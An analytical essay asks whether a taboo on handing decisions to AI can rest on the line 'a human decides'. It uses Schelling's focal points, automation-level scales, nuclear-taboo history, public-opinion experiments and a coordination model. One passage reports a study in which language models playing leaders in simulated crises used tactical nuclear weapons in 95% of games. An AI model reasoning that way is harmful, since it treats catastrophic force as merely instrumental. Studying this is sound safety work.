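# Whether a taboo on delegating authority to AI needs a clear line, and whether "a human decides" can be one

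## The claim that a taboo needs a clear line

A taboo is a prohibition that people refuse to weigh against costs and benefits, and breaking it brings revulsion or shared punishment. The best-known example in international politics is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. A similar taboo might stop governments and companies from handing final decisions to AI systems, such as who receives a benefit, who stays in prison, or whether to fire a weapon. The line usually proposed is "a human makes the final decision". The argument for doubting this line has three steps.

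1. A taboo lasts only if people can tell when someone has broken it.
2. For AI, the proposed line is that a human makes the final decision.
3. AI help comes in degrees, from fetching a document to settling the case, so there may be no line to see.

If all three steps hold, a taboo on delegation has no basis. The first step is a claim about how norms survive, and evidence from history and experiments can count for or against it. The third is a claim about technology and office work, and it is less decisive than it sounds.

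### Norms, taboos, laws and bright lines

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines a norm as a standard of right or wrong behaviour for people or states with a given identity. A taboo is an especially forceful norm that guards against something people see as dangerous. For Tannenwald, the taboo is the belief about the behaviour, not the behaviour itself, but she counts behaviour, the way people talk and the institutions they build as evidence of the belief. An agency that delegates nothing to AI because it has never bought an AI system is not observing a taboo, just as a country without nuclear weapons is not observing one when it doesn't use them.

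A law is different again because a state or a treaty makes it binding. Breaking a law isn't always taboo: speeding is illegal but revolts almost nobody. A taboo can also develop without a law, as the nuclear taboo did in Tannenwald's account, where there was no explicit legal ban on using nuclear weapons.

A bright line is a boundary that leaves little doubt about which side a case falls on. Its brightness has little to do with the size of the act that crosses it. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) gives an example from military aid. If the United States sent an ally $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts, observers would see less participation in the war than if it sent a single company of American infantry. Foreign soldiers are easy to recognise, but there is no clear amount of aid at which the supplier becomes a combatant.

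### Meeting in New York

A focal point is a solution people converge on without communicating, because each expects the others to find it obvious. Schelling (1980) introduced the idea with a set of puzzles in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In the most famous one, you and another person each have to choose where to meet in New York City, with no instructions, no earlier understanding and no way to contact each other. In a follow-up, you also have to choose the time of day.

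Any answer is correct if the other person gives it too. An absolute majority of Schelling's respondents chose to meet at the information booth at Grand Central Station, and virtually all of them chose noon. He called the sample unscientific and suspected that the answer had something to do with asking people in New Haven, Connecticut. Decades later, in an interview with Aaron Steelman (*Thomas Schelling*, 2005), he explained why. Many of the respondents were Yale students. Most men and women in New England then attended separate colleges, so couples met in New York, where their trains came into Grand Central. Later students "almost never" gave that answer. It had been obvious to a particular group of people at a particular time.

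In these experiments, a place is focal when it is prominent and unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who picked the house all met, while the four who picked crossroads each chose a different one. Another of Schelling's puzzles is closer to the situation of people who need a shared norm. Two commanders want as much territory as they can get without a fight, and each must draw the line his troops will occupy without knowing what the other has drawn. Most respondents on both sides followed the river. The 15 who avoided it drew 14 different lines. A road would have worked just as well in principle, but the map had several roads and none stood out. Although the commanders had opposed interests in where the line went, respondents still tended to choose the river because a slightly better line was worthless unless the other side drew it too.

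Extra information can also spoil a focal point. In a puzzle about sharing a tax bill, most respondents who knew only the two incomes split the bill in proportion to them. When Schelling added family size and spending habits to the question, most chose an even split. This matters for AI because a description of how an agency uses it will include dozens of details that somebody could think relevant.

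Tannenwald argues that focal points are not natural but depend on culture, politics and who the parties are, and that people had to create the line around nuclear weapons and then maintain it. The lack of an obvious line for AI today is therefore weak evidence that there will be none in twenty years, but there is also no reason to expect one to emerge from the technology itself.

### Rules and standards

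Lawyers distinguish two ways of wording a line, as a rule or as a standard. A 65 mile-per-hour speed limit is a rule, because legislators settle its content before anyone drives. A duty to drive "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard, because a judge decides afterwards what speed was reasonable given the rain, the traffic and the road. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) treats this difference as one of timing, separate from how simple or complex a law is.

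A bright line has to be a simple rule. "No refusal takes effect until an official has signed it" is a rule, while "Officials must keep meaningful control over refusals" is a standard. A forty-page schedule of which AI outputs need the signature of which grade of official is also a rule, but a newspaper reader could not use it to spot a breach. Standards can work well in court, where someone hears evidence and has the last word. But a taboo relies on many people reaching the same verdict on their own, most of them with little time or evidence.

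### Six ways to run a benefits agency

The six arrangements below differ only in how a hypothetical agency divides the work of deciding who qualifies for a disability payment. The staff, the claimants and the AI system are the same in all six.

- A: the AI assembles the file, and an official reads it and decides.
- B: the AI also scores the claim, say from 0 to 100, and an official decides with the score in view.
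- C: the AI recommends granting or refusing the claim and gives reasons. An official decides and writes the decision.
- D: the AI drafts the decision, and an official approves each one before it takes effect.
- E: the AI's decision takes effect unless an official objects within a day.
- F: the AI decides, and officials hear appeals.

Engineers dealt with this kind of series long before benefits agencies did. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a paper in the journal *Ergonomics*, reports that designers had traditionally given each task either to the human or to the machine. They turned to intermediate levels to keep operators involved, because people who have dropped out of the work perform badly when they return to it. The grey area that causes problems for the taboo therefore exists partly because people found it useful to create.

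*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people operate underwater vehicles from a distance, contains the best-known scale, which has ten levels. At level 1 the human does the whole job up to the point of carrying it out. At level 2 the computer works out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects one, which the human may or may not take. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the human approves. At level 6 it tells the human in time to be stopped, and goes ahead if the human doesn't intervene. At level 7 it acts and reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it judges that the human should know. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

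D and E match the definitions of levels 5 and 6 almost word for word. C belongs around level 3 or 4. F is harder to place because the claimant hears the result, as at level 7, but officials may learn of a case only when someone appeals, which is nearer to level 8. A and B fit badly near the bottom of the scale, because it tracks choosing and acting, while they automate the work that comes before a choice. Later versions of the scale therefore rate four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing, and acting. An agency could automate the first stage completely and the third not at all, so there may be no single answer to how much the AI has taken over, even in one office.

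Delegation to AI comes in degrees, but there could still be a line. Military aid comes in degrees too, and sending infantry is still a conspicuous break. On a scale with ten levels, some of the steps from one level to the next may be differences of kind. The difficulty with AI is that there are several such steps, and people can give good reasons for drawing the line at different ones.

### Where delegation begins

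Readers may want to choose their own answer before going on. Here are three that a reasonable person could defend.

The boundary between C and D depends on who writes the decision. An official who has to write it must at least form a view that can go on paper, whereas an official who is handed a draft can approve it just because nothing in it alarms them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) offers a formal version of this idea. It borrows a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which is a program that stops at certain points, sends a question to an outside source, and continues with the answer. In the paper's model, the human is the outside source. A question to the human counts as real only if the answer could still lead to at least two different outputs, and halting the machine with no output does not count as one of them.

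That gives three kinds of human involvement. In "trivial monitoring", the machine asks the human no real questions, and the human can only let it finish or stop it. In "endpoint action", it asks exactly one question, and the answer is the output. In "involved interaction", it asks more than one, with no fixed limit. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the three with a route planner. A driver who receives one route and can only accept or reject it is a trivial monitor. A driver who picks among several routes performs an endpoint action. A driver who discusses the trip with the software, which may suggest taking the train instead, is in an involved interaction.

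On this account, C is an endpoint action. E is trivial monitoring, and so is D if the official can only accept or reject the draft, which puts D and E on the same side of the line. But small changes to the system can change this result. If the official in D could also edit the draft, D would become an endpoint action. And if rejecting a drafted refusal means the claimant gets the money, the official is choosing between two outcomes, so the question is a real one. An outsider who knows only that "officials approve each decision" cannot tell which of these systems the agency runs.

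Supporters of a line between D and E can argue that it marks where decisions no longer depend on human action. If every official stayed home for a week, no claims would be decided under A, B, C or D, but under E and F decisions would continue without any human action. Of the three boundaries, this is the closest to what the words "a human makes the final decision" literally require. Its weakness is that the difference between D and E can shrink to one click per case, leaving officials with formal authority (the recognised right to decide) but little real authority (effective control over what is decided).

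The case for drawing the line between E and F is that the timing of human review matters to claimants, especially someone whose rent is due that week. Under E, an official has a chance to stop a refusal before it does any harm. Under F, a human may not see the refusal until months later, and only if the claimant appeals. Claimants who are ill, or who don't know they can appeal, may never reach a human. However, an appeal officer under F may hold a hearing and read the whole file, so a contested claim may get more human thought than it would under D.

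The line could also be earlier. If the agency's practice under B is to refuse every claim that scores below 40, the score determines the refusal and the official only enters it. Even under A, a medical letter that the software leaves out of the file will not influence the decision.

So none of the boundaries between the six arrangements seems to stand out the way the single house does on Schelling's map. They are more like its many crossroads. If one boundary could serve as the obvious line, as the river does, it is probably the one between D and E, because the difference between agreeing to something and merely not objecting is familiar well outside computing. But that is a guess about what other people would find obvious. It could be checked with Schelling's method, by asking people separately where they expect the others to draw the line among the six arrangements.

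### Clear lines and protective lines

Whether a line is clear is a separate question from whether it protects what people care about, though arguments about AI often conflate the two. A speed limit is clear, but a driver doing 60 on ice is dangerous despite being within it, and one doing 70 on an empty road in good weather has broken it but may have endangered nobody. Kaplow discusses this as the over- and underinclusiveness of rules, which can prohibit conduct they were not meant to cover and miss conduct they were meant to prohibit.

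A line between D and E would have both faults. It would permit an office where officials approve each draft in six seconds, but forbid one where they let routine grants through by default and spend the time saved on the hardest tenth of the claims. Whether that makes it a bad line depends on what the line is for. A claimant might want an accurate decision, a person who has understood the case, or somebody to hold responsible when the decision goes wrong, and an arrangement that does well on one of these can do badly on another. Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction gives human judgement the most room to catch errors and bring in human values, but that it also makes it harder to say who was responsible for the outcome.

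The common objections bear on different questions. If officials often approve whatever the machine drafts, the line protects less, but anyone can still see whether they approved. The objection that AI help forms a continuum challenges the line's clarity, and would not weaken the reasons for wanting a human to decide. A line can also be clear without protecting much. For example, the line between supplying an ally and sending troops is about as clear as such lines get, although $5 billion worth of supplies can be used to kill far more people than one company of infantry could.

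## How the line between nuclear and conventional weapons has held

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In his Nobel lecture, Schelling gives much of the credit to a convention, which is something people treat as agreed although they never formally agreed to it. He argues that nuclear weapons are unique largely because people see them as unique. Their destructive power can't explain where the line runs, because by the end of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency engineers could build nuclear weapons with less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners thought the taboo shouldn't cover these "little" weapons, but it did.

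Engineers express a bomb's yield as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. The W54, a warhead that the US Army fielded in the early 1960s on a launcher small enough for a jeep, had a yield of 10 to 20 tons. The GBU-43/B, the most powerful conventional bomb the United States has dropped in combat, has a yield of about 11 tons, so the smallest nuclear weapons overlap with the largest conventional ones. Yields vary far more among nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025) gives four settings for the American B61-12 bomb, from 300 to 50,000 tons, and 300,000 tons for the Minuteman III missile. The norm separates nuclear from conventional weapons, where the difference in destruction can be close to zero. A line based on destruction would fall somewhere within the nuclear range, perhaps between a weapon that wrecks a few streets and one that destroys a city.

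### Attempts to blur the line

John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, wanted to erase the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. In February 1953 he told the National Security Council that the United States should break down "this false distinction", and in October he said it must somehow "remove the taboo" from using nuclear weapons. A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy document that put them on the same footing as other munitions. Six months after that, the United States told a closed NATO meeting that nuclear weapons had in effect become conventional. In March 1955 Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

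These statements did not make nuclear weapons ordinary. Schelling reads them as exhortation, and argues that a tacit convention can be harder to destroy than a written one because it exists in other people's minds rather than on paper. Actually using the weapons might have destroyed it. In 1954 Dulles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed atomic bombs to relieve the besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam. According to the historian McGeorge Bundy, whom Schelling follows here, they were thinking partly of making such bombs internationally acceptable. The crisis over Quemoy, an island that Taiwan's government held just off the Chinese coast, offered an even better opportunity to do that. Short-range weapons fired at an invasion fleet would have killed soldiers at sea, in defence, with no civilians nearby. Schelling thinks Eisenhower might have authorised that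 and European allies might have approved. China did not invade, so this was never tested, and the convention's early survival was partly luck.

By September 1964 the official language had reversed. President Lyndon Johnson said that "there is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and spoke of 19 years in which no nation had used a nuclear weapon against another. Schelling was struck that Johnson counted the years. Johnson treated the years of restraint as something the nuclear powers had built up and could lose.

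Governments also spent money on the distinction. The Kennedy administration pressed NATO to build up expensive conventional forces in Europe so that it would not have to rely on nuclear ones. The Soviet Union officially denied that a European war could stay non-nuclear, yet through the 1960s it paid for aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, an ability that would have been useless if such a war was bound to go nuclear. This spending is better evidence of a shared line than any declaration, because it went against the Soviet Union's own public position.

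The neutron bomb tested the line from another direction. It is a small nuclear weapon whose radiation kills at distances where blast and heat are comparatively moderate. Its opponents used what became known as the firebreak argument, after the strip of land that foresters clear to stop a fire spreading. The argument doesn't depend on the first weapon doing much damage:

1. A small or "clean" nuclear weapon is tempting in situations where leaders would rule out a large one.
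2. Once someone has used it, a slightly larger weapon is only slightly worse, and so is the next.
3. No yield along the way stands out as the place to stop.
4. The only stopping place that both sides can expect each other to recognise is before the first nuclear weapon of any size.

So a mild nuclear weapon can be more dangerous to the norm than a terrible one. This argument had already come up in a fierce debate about the neutron bomb some 15 years before the Carter administration considered the weapon in the late 1970s. An anti-nuclear reaction then kept Carter from deploying it. The Reagan administration did begin producing neutron warheads in 1981, but it stored them in the United States, and nobody has used one in war.

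Step 2 is a prediction, and Schelling admits that nobody knows whether it is right. If Truman had used the bomb in Korea, or Nixon in Vietnam, people might have felt the horror of Hiroshima again, and more strongly. Or they might have come to see nuclear weapons as a useful way to shorten wars.

Opponents of peaceful nuclear explosions made the related argument that such projects would accustom the world to nuclear explosions, and Schelling says this objection was decisive. Engineers had proposed blasting new river beds in northern Russia, a canal to bypass part of the Nile, and harbours in developing countries. In the 1970s, Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismiss, without argument, a plan to generate electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns.

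Fear of fallout was a more practical objection. *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026) places Project Chariot, an American plan to dig a harbour in Alaska with nuclear explosives, in a history of public alarm about radioactive debris. The 1954 Castle Bravo test had been about two and a half times as powerful as scientists predicted, and its fallout contaminated nearby atolls, American servicemen and Japanese fishermen. The United States never carried out Chariot, but the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred peaceful nuclear explosions between the 1960s and the 1980s, and the taboo on using nuclear weapons in war survived them. Perhaps observers could easily tell an underground blast for a gas field from an attack on an army. If so, the line could survive more blurring than its defenders feared.

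### Infantry and airstrips

Schelling's comparison of $5 billion in military supplies with one company of infantry is one of several examples about nationality in war. The United States has always warned its military aid personnel to avoid anything that others could see as combat. When it considered intervening at Dien Bien Phu, officials ruled out ground troops and thought that flying reconnaissance would count less as intervention than bombing. The line survived these different degrees of help because governments were careful about one conspicuous thing, whether their own people fought, and let other kinds of help vary. A norm about AI would need someone to choose the equivalent of sending infantry and keep it conspicuous.

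Schelling describes a stranger case from the Korean War. American aircraft did not bomb airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. By his account, Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria therefore touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on their way to American targets, even though landing there did not change who was flying, where the aircraft came from or what they would hit.

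Both governments wanted to keep the war out of China, and the touchdown let each keep treating the border as a limit. A token act was enough because the line was meant to let two enemies coordinate, which required only a signal both could recognise. An official who approves an AI's draft without reading it also performs a token act. That approval may help stop agencies from openly removing people from decisions, but it does nothing for a claimant who wanted a person to consider the case.

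### How the taboo was built, and what else might explain it

Tannenwald's history starts with revulsion at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and follows the people who turned it into a prohibition. They included anti-nuclear campaigners, governments without nuclear weapons that pressed the issue at the United Nations, and Soviet diplomats, who had an interest in stigmatising a weapon in which the United States was ahead. Each crisis that passed without nuclear use strengthened the tradition of non-use and made it harder for the next leader to break. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear taboo* quotes her description of the result as a "bright line" norm, meaning that any use of nuclear weapons would immediately put everyone in a new world.

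The taboo could restrain leaders who came to find nuclear use unthinkable, as well as those who did not but expected voters or allies to punish it. Dulles was plainly in the second group, because he deplored the taboo and so must have believed that other people held it. During the Korean War, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead with Truman not to use the bomb. Goddard and Larkin quote an American official from the period who thought atomic and conventional bombing might achieve identical military results but have vastly different effects on world opinion. The official saw a bright line between the two and took it into account, perhaps without sharing the taboo.

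The main rival explanation is deterrence, the idea that leaders hold back because they fear retaliation. Schelling accepts that it explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons against each other. It explains less about wars against countries without nuclear weapons, including Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The Soviet Union lost that war, and as far as Schelling knew, there was not even a public discussion of using nuclear weapons in it. Deterrence can still explain some of these cases, because a nuclear-armed ally might have retaliated on the victim's behalf.

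A simpler explanation is that nuclear weapons may rarely have been the best military option, since many wars offer no suitable targets and radiation hampers one's own army. This may explain much of their non-use, but it doesn't explain why Dulles felt obstructed.

Leaders may also have worried about their reputation, or about setting a precedent that others would follow. Goddard and Larkin point out that damage to reputation depends on the same bright line as the taboo. A president who fears condemnation for using a tiny nuclear weapon, but not for using a larger conventional one, assumes that others see the two as different in kind. That president need not have any moral feelings about nuclear weapons, so this explanation competes with the idea of the taboo as inner revulsion, but it still supports the claim that the line matters.

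Chance may also have helped the line hold. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, raises the possibility of survivorship bias, since we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use. That concern is fair for all-out war but less convincing for a single bomb at Dien Bien Phu, because many people would have survived to record it.

### Asking the public

If the taboo works partly through public opinion, surveys can help test for it. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) ran a survey experiment for *Atomic Aversion* and concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, with few features of a taboo.

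Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms* reports that the polling firm YouGov recruited five groups of about 150 people for the study. In the main experiment, participants read an invented news story about terrorists in Syria who had obtained stolen Russian nuclear weapons, then chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the terrorists' base. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the group.

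When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to succeed, people preferred the conventional one by roughly four to one. When the conventional strike's chance of success dropped to 70%, 51.4% preferred the nuclear strike, and when it dropped to 45%, 68.6% did. More people would accept a nuclear strike after the fact, with nearly 48% approving even when it had no advantage. In another version, 39% preferred the nuclear strike when it was twice as likely to work but would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians, compared with 100 for the conventional strike.

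With groups this small, the sampling error is about eight percentage points either way, so the 51.4% doesn't establish that a majority preferred the nuclear option. But the rise from about a fifth to about half is much too large to be sampling error. A difference of 20 percentage points in effectiveness should not change the minds of people who refuse to weigh a prohibition against its drawbacks.

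The experiment is strong evidence against an absolute taboo among the American public, but much weaker evidence against a line that people value for what it prevents. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) reports that most of those who still preferred conventional weapons worried about setting a dangerous precedent and did not cite moral aversion. Press and colleagues rightly count this as reasoning about consequences, but it is also the firebreak argument. A single nuclear strike on a base in Syria can set a dangerous precedent only if there is a line for it to cross, and a conventional strike of the same size would set no such precedent.

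In a later experiment with higher stakes, Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, described a war that Iran had started. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the war had already killed more than 10,000 American service members, and a ground invasion would probably kill another 20,000. The alternative was to bomb a major Iranian city, with conventional weapons that would kill 100,000 civilians or nuclear weapons that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that just over 59% of respondents would support a president who ordered the nuclear strike, at either death toll. Fewer than half preferred the strike that would kill 2 million, so some of that support was deference to a decision the president had already made.

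Goddard and Larkin review later studies, whose results are mixed. A follow-up by Dill, Sagan and Valentino found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel, though support for nuclear use fell as expected civilian deaths rose. Carpenter and Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with questions and framing about the laws of war, and found that norms against targeting civilians did restrain respondents. In several other studies, support dropped when people learned about the disadvantages of nuclear use. Smetana and Onderco surveyed Russian citizens and found no support even for a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area. This result is the most useful for judging the line itself, because the scenario involved no deaths for people to object to.

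### Holding the casualties constant

In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of each option at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults about a hypothetical war in which China and Russia were fighting Japan over resources in the East China Sea, and the United States was considering a strike on a munitions factory. The strikes varied in target country, weapon type (one of six), chance of success (65% or 95%) and expected death toll ("some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people). Respondents saw ten pairs of strikes, rated each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and chose one from each pair.

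The effects on approval, with the other features held constant, were as follows.

| Change in the strike | Change in approval (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
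| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |

Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties mattered most, followed by weapon type. That matches what respondents reported, since 71.4% called the number of deaths very important and 57.6% called weapon type very influential. But approval ratings fell more when the weapon changed from conventional to nuclear than when the death toll went from lowest to highest. Any ranking depends on how far apart the options are, and "a massive amount" could mean almost anything. The safer conclusion is that both had large effects and that respondents underrated the effect of weapon type.

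The researchers also estimated the effect of weapon type separately at each death toll. Approval was about 1.1 points lower for nuclear strikes than for conventional ones when the strike would kill "some" people, but only about 0.7 points lower when it would kill "a massive amount". For a strike on a Russian factory with a 65% chance of success, their estimates imply an approval rating of about 1.8 if the strike is nuclear and has the lowest death toll, and about 2.2 if it is conventional and has the highest. On average, then, these respondents disliked the small nuclear strike more than the massively lethal conventional one, which fits Schelling's point that small size is no excuse for using a nuclear weapon.

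This result is open to doubt because respondents may not have believed the death toll they were given. Someone who read that a nuclear attack would kill only "some" people may have privately added deaths from fallout or from the war that could follow. The experiment held the stated death toll constant, but the toll people expected may still have varied.

Allison and colleagues checked one version of this worry by asking respondents whether China would respond to each type of strike with a significant counterattack. The answers had little relation to how averse respondents were to using each weapon. After a conventional strike, 87.1% expected a counterattack, compared with 87.6% after a chemical strike. Respondents thought cluster munitions were the most likely to provoke one, yet were fairly willing to use them. But the researchers didn't ask how bad the counterattack would be, and people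 may expect a far worse one after a nuclear strike on a nuclear power.

Offered a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success or a non-nuclear one with a 65% chance, respondents chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time. To explain the difference from the 2013 result, Allison and colleagues suggest that people tolerate nuclear weapons less when they have more options and when the enemy can retaliate in kind, which terrorists in Syria could not do. If so, some of the restraint that looks like a norm may come from deterrence.

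None of these experiments shows whether the taboo has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and its leaders began making nuclear threats. *Investigating the strength of the "nuclear taboo" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, a June 2026 conference paper, repeats pre-invasion experiments with 13,200 respondents to find out, but its abstract reports no result. *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, an article from the Indian defence institute IDSA, calls the taboo "fast diminishing" and blames explicit threats by world leaders. Threats are ambiguous evidence, however, since they frighten people partly because nuclear use would be such a conspicuous break with the taboo.

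Surveys of the public also can't establish what a president or a general would do. According to an analysis in Lawfare, deterrence is a strong restraint in some circumstances, but optimists significantly overstate the strength of the norm against nuclear use. Its evidence is that policymakers have seriously considered using nuclear weapons and that public support for using them is high, even when a foreign country would do so.

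AI systems may not share whatever aversion people have to using nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, language models played the leaders in simulated crises, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. The models mostly discussed nuclear use in instrumental terms. They had certainly encountered much writing about the taboo in training, so knowing about the line was not enough to make them observe it. But a simulated war harms no one, and human players also do things in games that they would not do in office.

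### Arguing the line away

Dulles tried to get rid of the line by denying that it meant anything. Goddard and Larkin describe a subtler approach, in which people accept the moral reasons behind the taboo and use them to defend a new kind of nuclear weapon.

These weapons combine low yield with accurate guidance. Half of Minuteman III warheads are expected to land within about 120 to 200 metres of their target. For the guided B61-12 bomb, the figure may be under five metres, so a much smaller explosion can destroy the same silo. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minuteman missiles, and perhaps as few as 700 with precision weapons. The low figure assumes that the bombs explode in the air, which limits fallout. No nuclear weapon is precise in a crowded city, and fire and radiation are hard to predict anywhere.

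Accurate nuclear weapons that kill few civilians weaken the taboo if people object to nuclear weapons because they slaughter civilians, but should have no effect if people object to any weapon that is nuclear. Smaller weapons could also either weaken or strengthen deterrence. Using them has less severe consequences, which could encourage nuclear use, but they also make a threat to retaliate more believable, which could prevent it.

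Goddard and Larkin emphasize how people argue. Campaigners for a ban have described nuclear weapons as uniquely indiscriminate and inhumane. This argument is powerful against a 300-kiloton warhead, but it lets an opponent reply that a discriminate weapon must then be acceptable. In the 1980s, when American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence for relying on mass slaughter, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered that there were moral grounds for building more precise weapons. If such replies succeed, the important moral boundary could shift from nuclear versus conventional to precise versus imprecise, which is a matter of degree with no obvious place to draw the line.

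A line around human decisions would be open to the same argument. If its defenders say that officials must decide because machines make too many mistakes, their reasoning will favor the machine once it makes fewer mistakes than the officials. They could instead claim that people are owed a decision by another person, which doesn't depend on the error rate, but they would have to persuade people who would rather have the more accurate decision.

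In August 2026 the Pentagon was planning new guidance that would give more weight to tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for limited or regional use, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the under secretary responsible for policy, said the aim was to offer the president "credible, rational nuclear options" in proportion to limited American interests. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, presented the change as a way to make adversaries less likely to use such weapons first. Donlevy (2026), in *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder*, notes that the United States had decommissioned most of its tactical arsenal in the 1990s and calls the return to these weapons a mistake. Schelling had warned in 2005 that advertising a readiness to use nuclear weapons, or a need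 for new ones, could weaken the attitude against their use that six decades of abstinence had built. Correll would presumably reply that a rival who expects no response to a small nuclear strike is a greater danger to that attitude.

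## Why people who enforce a norm together rely on kinds, not degrees

The firebreak argument depends on the claim that a limit somewhere on the scale of yields, such as five kilotons, would not hold even if every government thought it sensible. *Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical reason to believe this. The argument applies to any norm that people can enforce only together, so it would also apply to a norm about AI.

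A categorical norm applies to a kind of act, whatever its size, as the norm against chemical weapons does. A degree-based norm applies once some continuous quantity passes a set amount, as would a norm of sanctioning any government that kills more than 1% of its civilians. When Barack Obama considered going to war with Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, over chemical weapons, critics pointed out that he had done little while Assad killed roughly 100,000 civilians. Hoffman and colleagues reply that a norm against chemical weapons can survive, while a norm against killing too many civilians is much harder to sustain. If they are right, it made sense to defend the chemical weapons norm, even though people care about the number of deaths and the type of weapon is a poor proxy for it.

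### Two witnesses

The model has two witnesses to a possible violation. Each decides, without consulting the other, whether to punish it by imposing sanctions, joining a boycott or condemning it in public. Each wants to do whatever the other does. Someone who punishes alone bears the burden and achieves little, and someone who stays out while the other punishes does worse than if she had joined in. These are the payoffs to one witness, with the numbers from the draft's main example.

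| | The other punishes | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| She punishes | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| She abstains | c = 2 | d = 4 |

Suppose she thinks the other will punish with probability x. Punishing then earns her 4x on average, and abstaining earns 2x + 4(1 − x). Punishing is better when x is above two thirds. In general, it is better when x is above

p = (d − b) / (a − c + d − b),

which is 4/6, or about 0.67, in this example. So p measures how confident a witness must be of having company before she acts. It rises when punishing alone gets more costly. If b were 2 instead of 0, p would be 0.5.

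The payoffs don't depend on how bad the violation was. A country that joins a trade embargo loses the same exports whether the target killed 1% of its civilians or 3%. This is a strong assumption, and relaxing it changes the result somewhat, as explained below.

The other main assumption, that punishers want others to join them, has some support outside the model. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* cites field research in which people reduced the burden of punishing by coordinating it. The assumption fits a boycott better than a newspaper reader's disgust at a story, since she can feel disgusted on her own. Taboos involve both revulsion and shared punishment, and the model is mainly about the punishment.

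### How a degree-based norm unravels

Two witnesses might share a norm of punishing any agency in which AI does more than 50% of the work of deciding cases. As outsiders, they can't measure that share exactly, so each forms her own estimate, which may be off by up to ten percentage points in either direction. Before seeing any evidence, each considers every share equally likely. Each intends to punish the agency if her estimate is above 50%.

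1. A witness whose estimate is exactly 50% has no idea whether the other's estimate is higher or lower, so she gives the other a 50% chance of punishing.
2. At those odds, punishing earns her 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, and abstaining earns her 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. She abstains.
3. With an estimate of 51%, the chance that the other is above the cut-off is about 55%, which is still too low. It reaches 67% only when her own estimate is 53.7%. Anyone with an estimate between 50% and 53.7% will therefore abstain, although the norm tells her to punish.
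4. The other witness can work this out too. The cut-off that matters is now 53.7%, and a witness whose estimate is just above that has the same reason to abstain as the first witness had at 50%.
5. The cut-off moves to 57.3%, then 61%, and keeps rising until nobody punishes any amount of delegation.

(The draft's own formula makes each step 3.1 points instead of 3.7, because it applies an expression that is correct only when p is below a half. The conclusion is the same.)

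More accurate estimates don't help. If witnesses could judge the share to within one point, each step would be a tenth as long, but nothing would stop the next one. When p is below a half, the cut-off moves in the other direction, because a witness just below it would rather punish than risk standing aside. The norm then expands until people punish everything, so a norm against "too much" AI would end up forbidding an agency from using software to find a file.

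Only p = 0.5 exactly would keep the cut-off where it started, and nothing makes the payoffs come out that way.

The result doesn't depend on people reasoning through a dozen rounds of what others expect, which they rarely do. Hoffman and colleagues simulated a population of players who did no reasoning. Strategies that earned more became more common, and a few players switched to a random cut-off each round. With p above a half, the average cut-off rose steadily until everyone had stopped punishing, and the average across 500 runs showed the same pattern.

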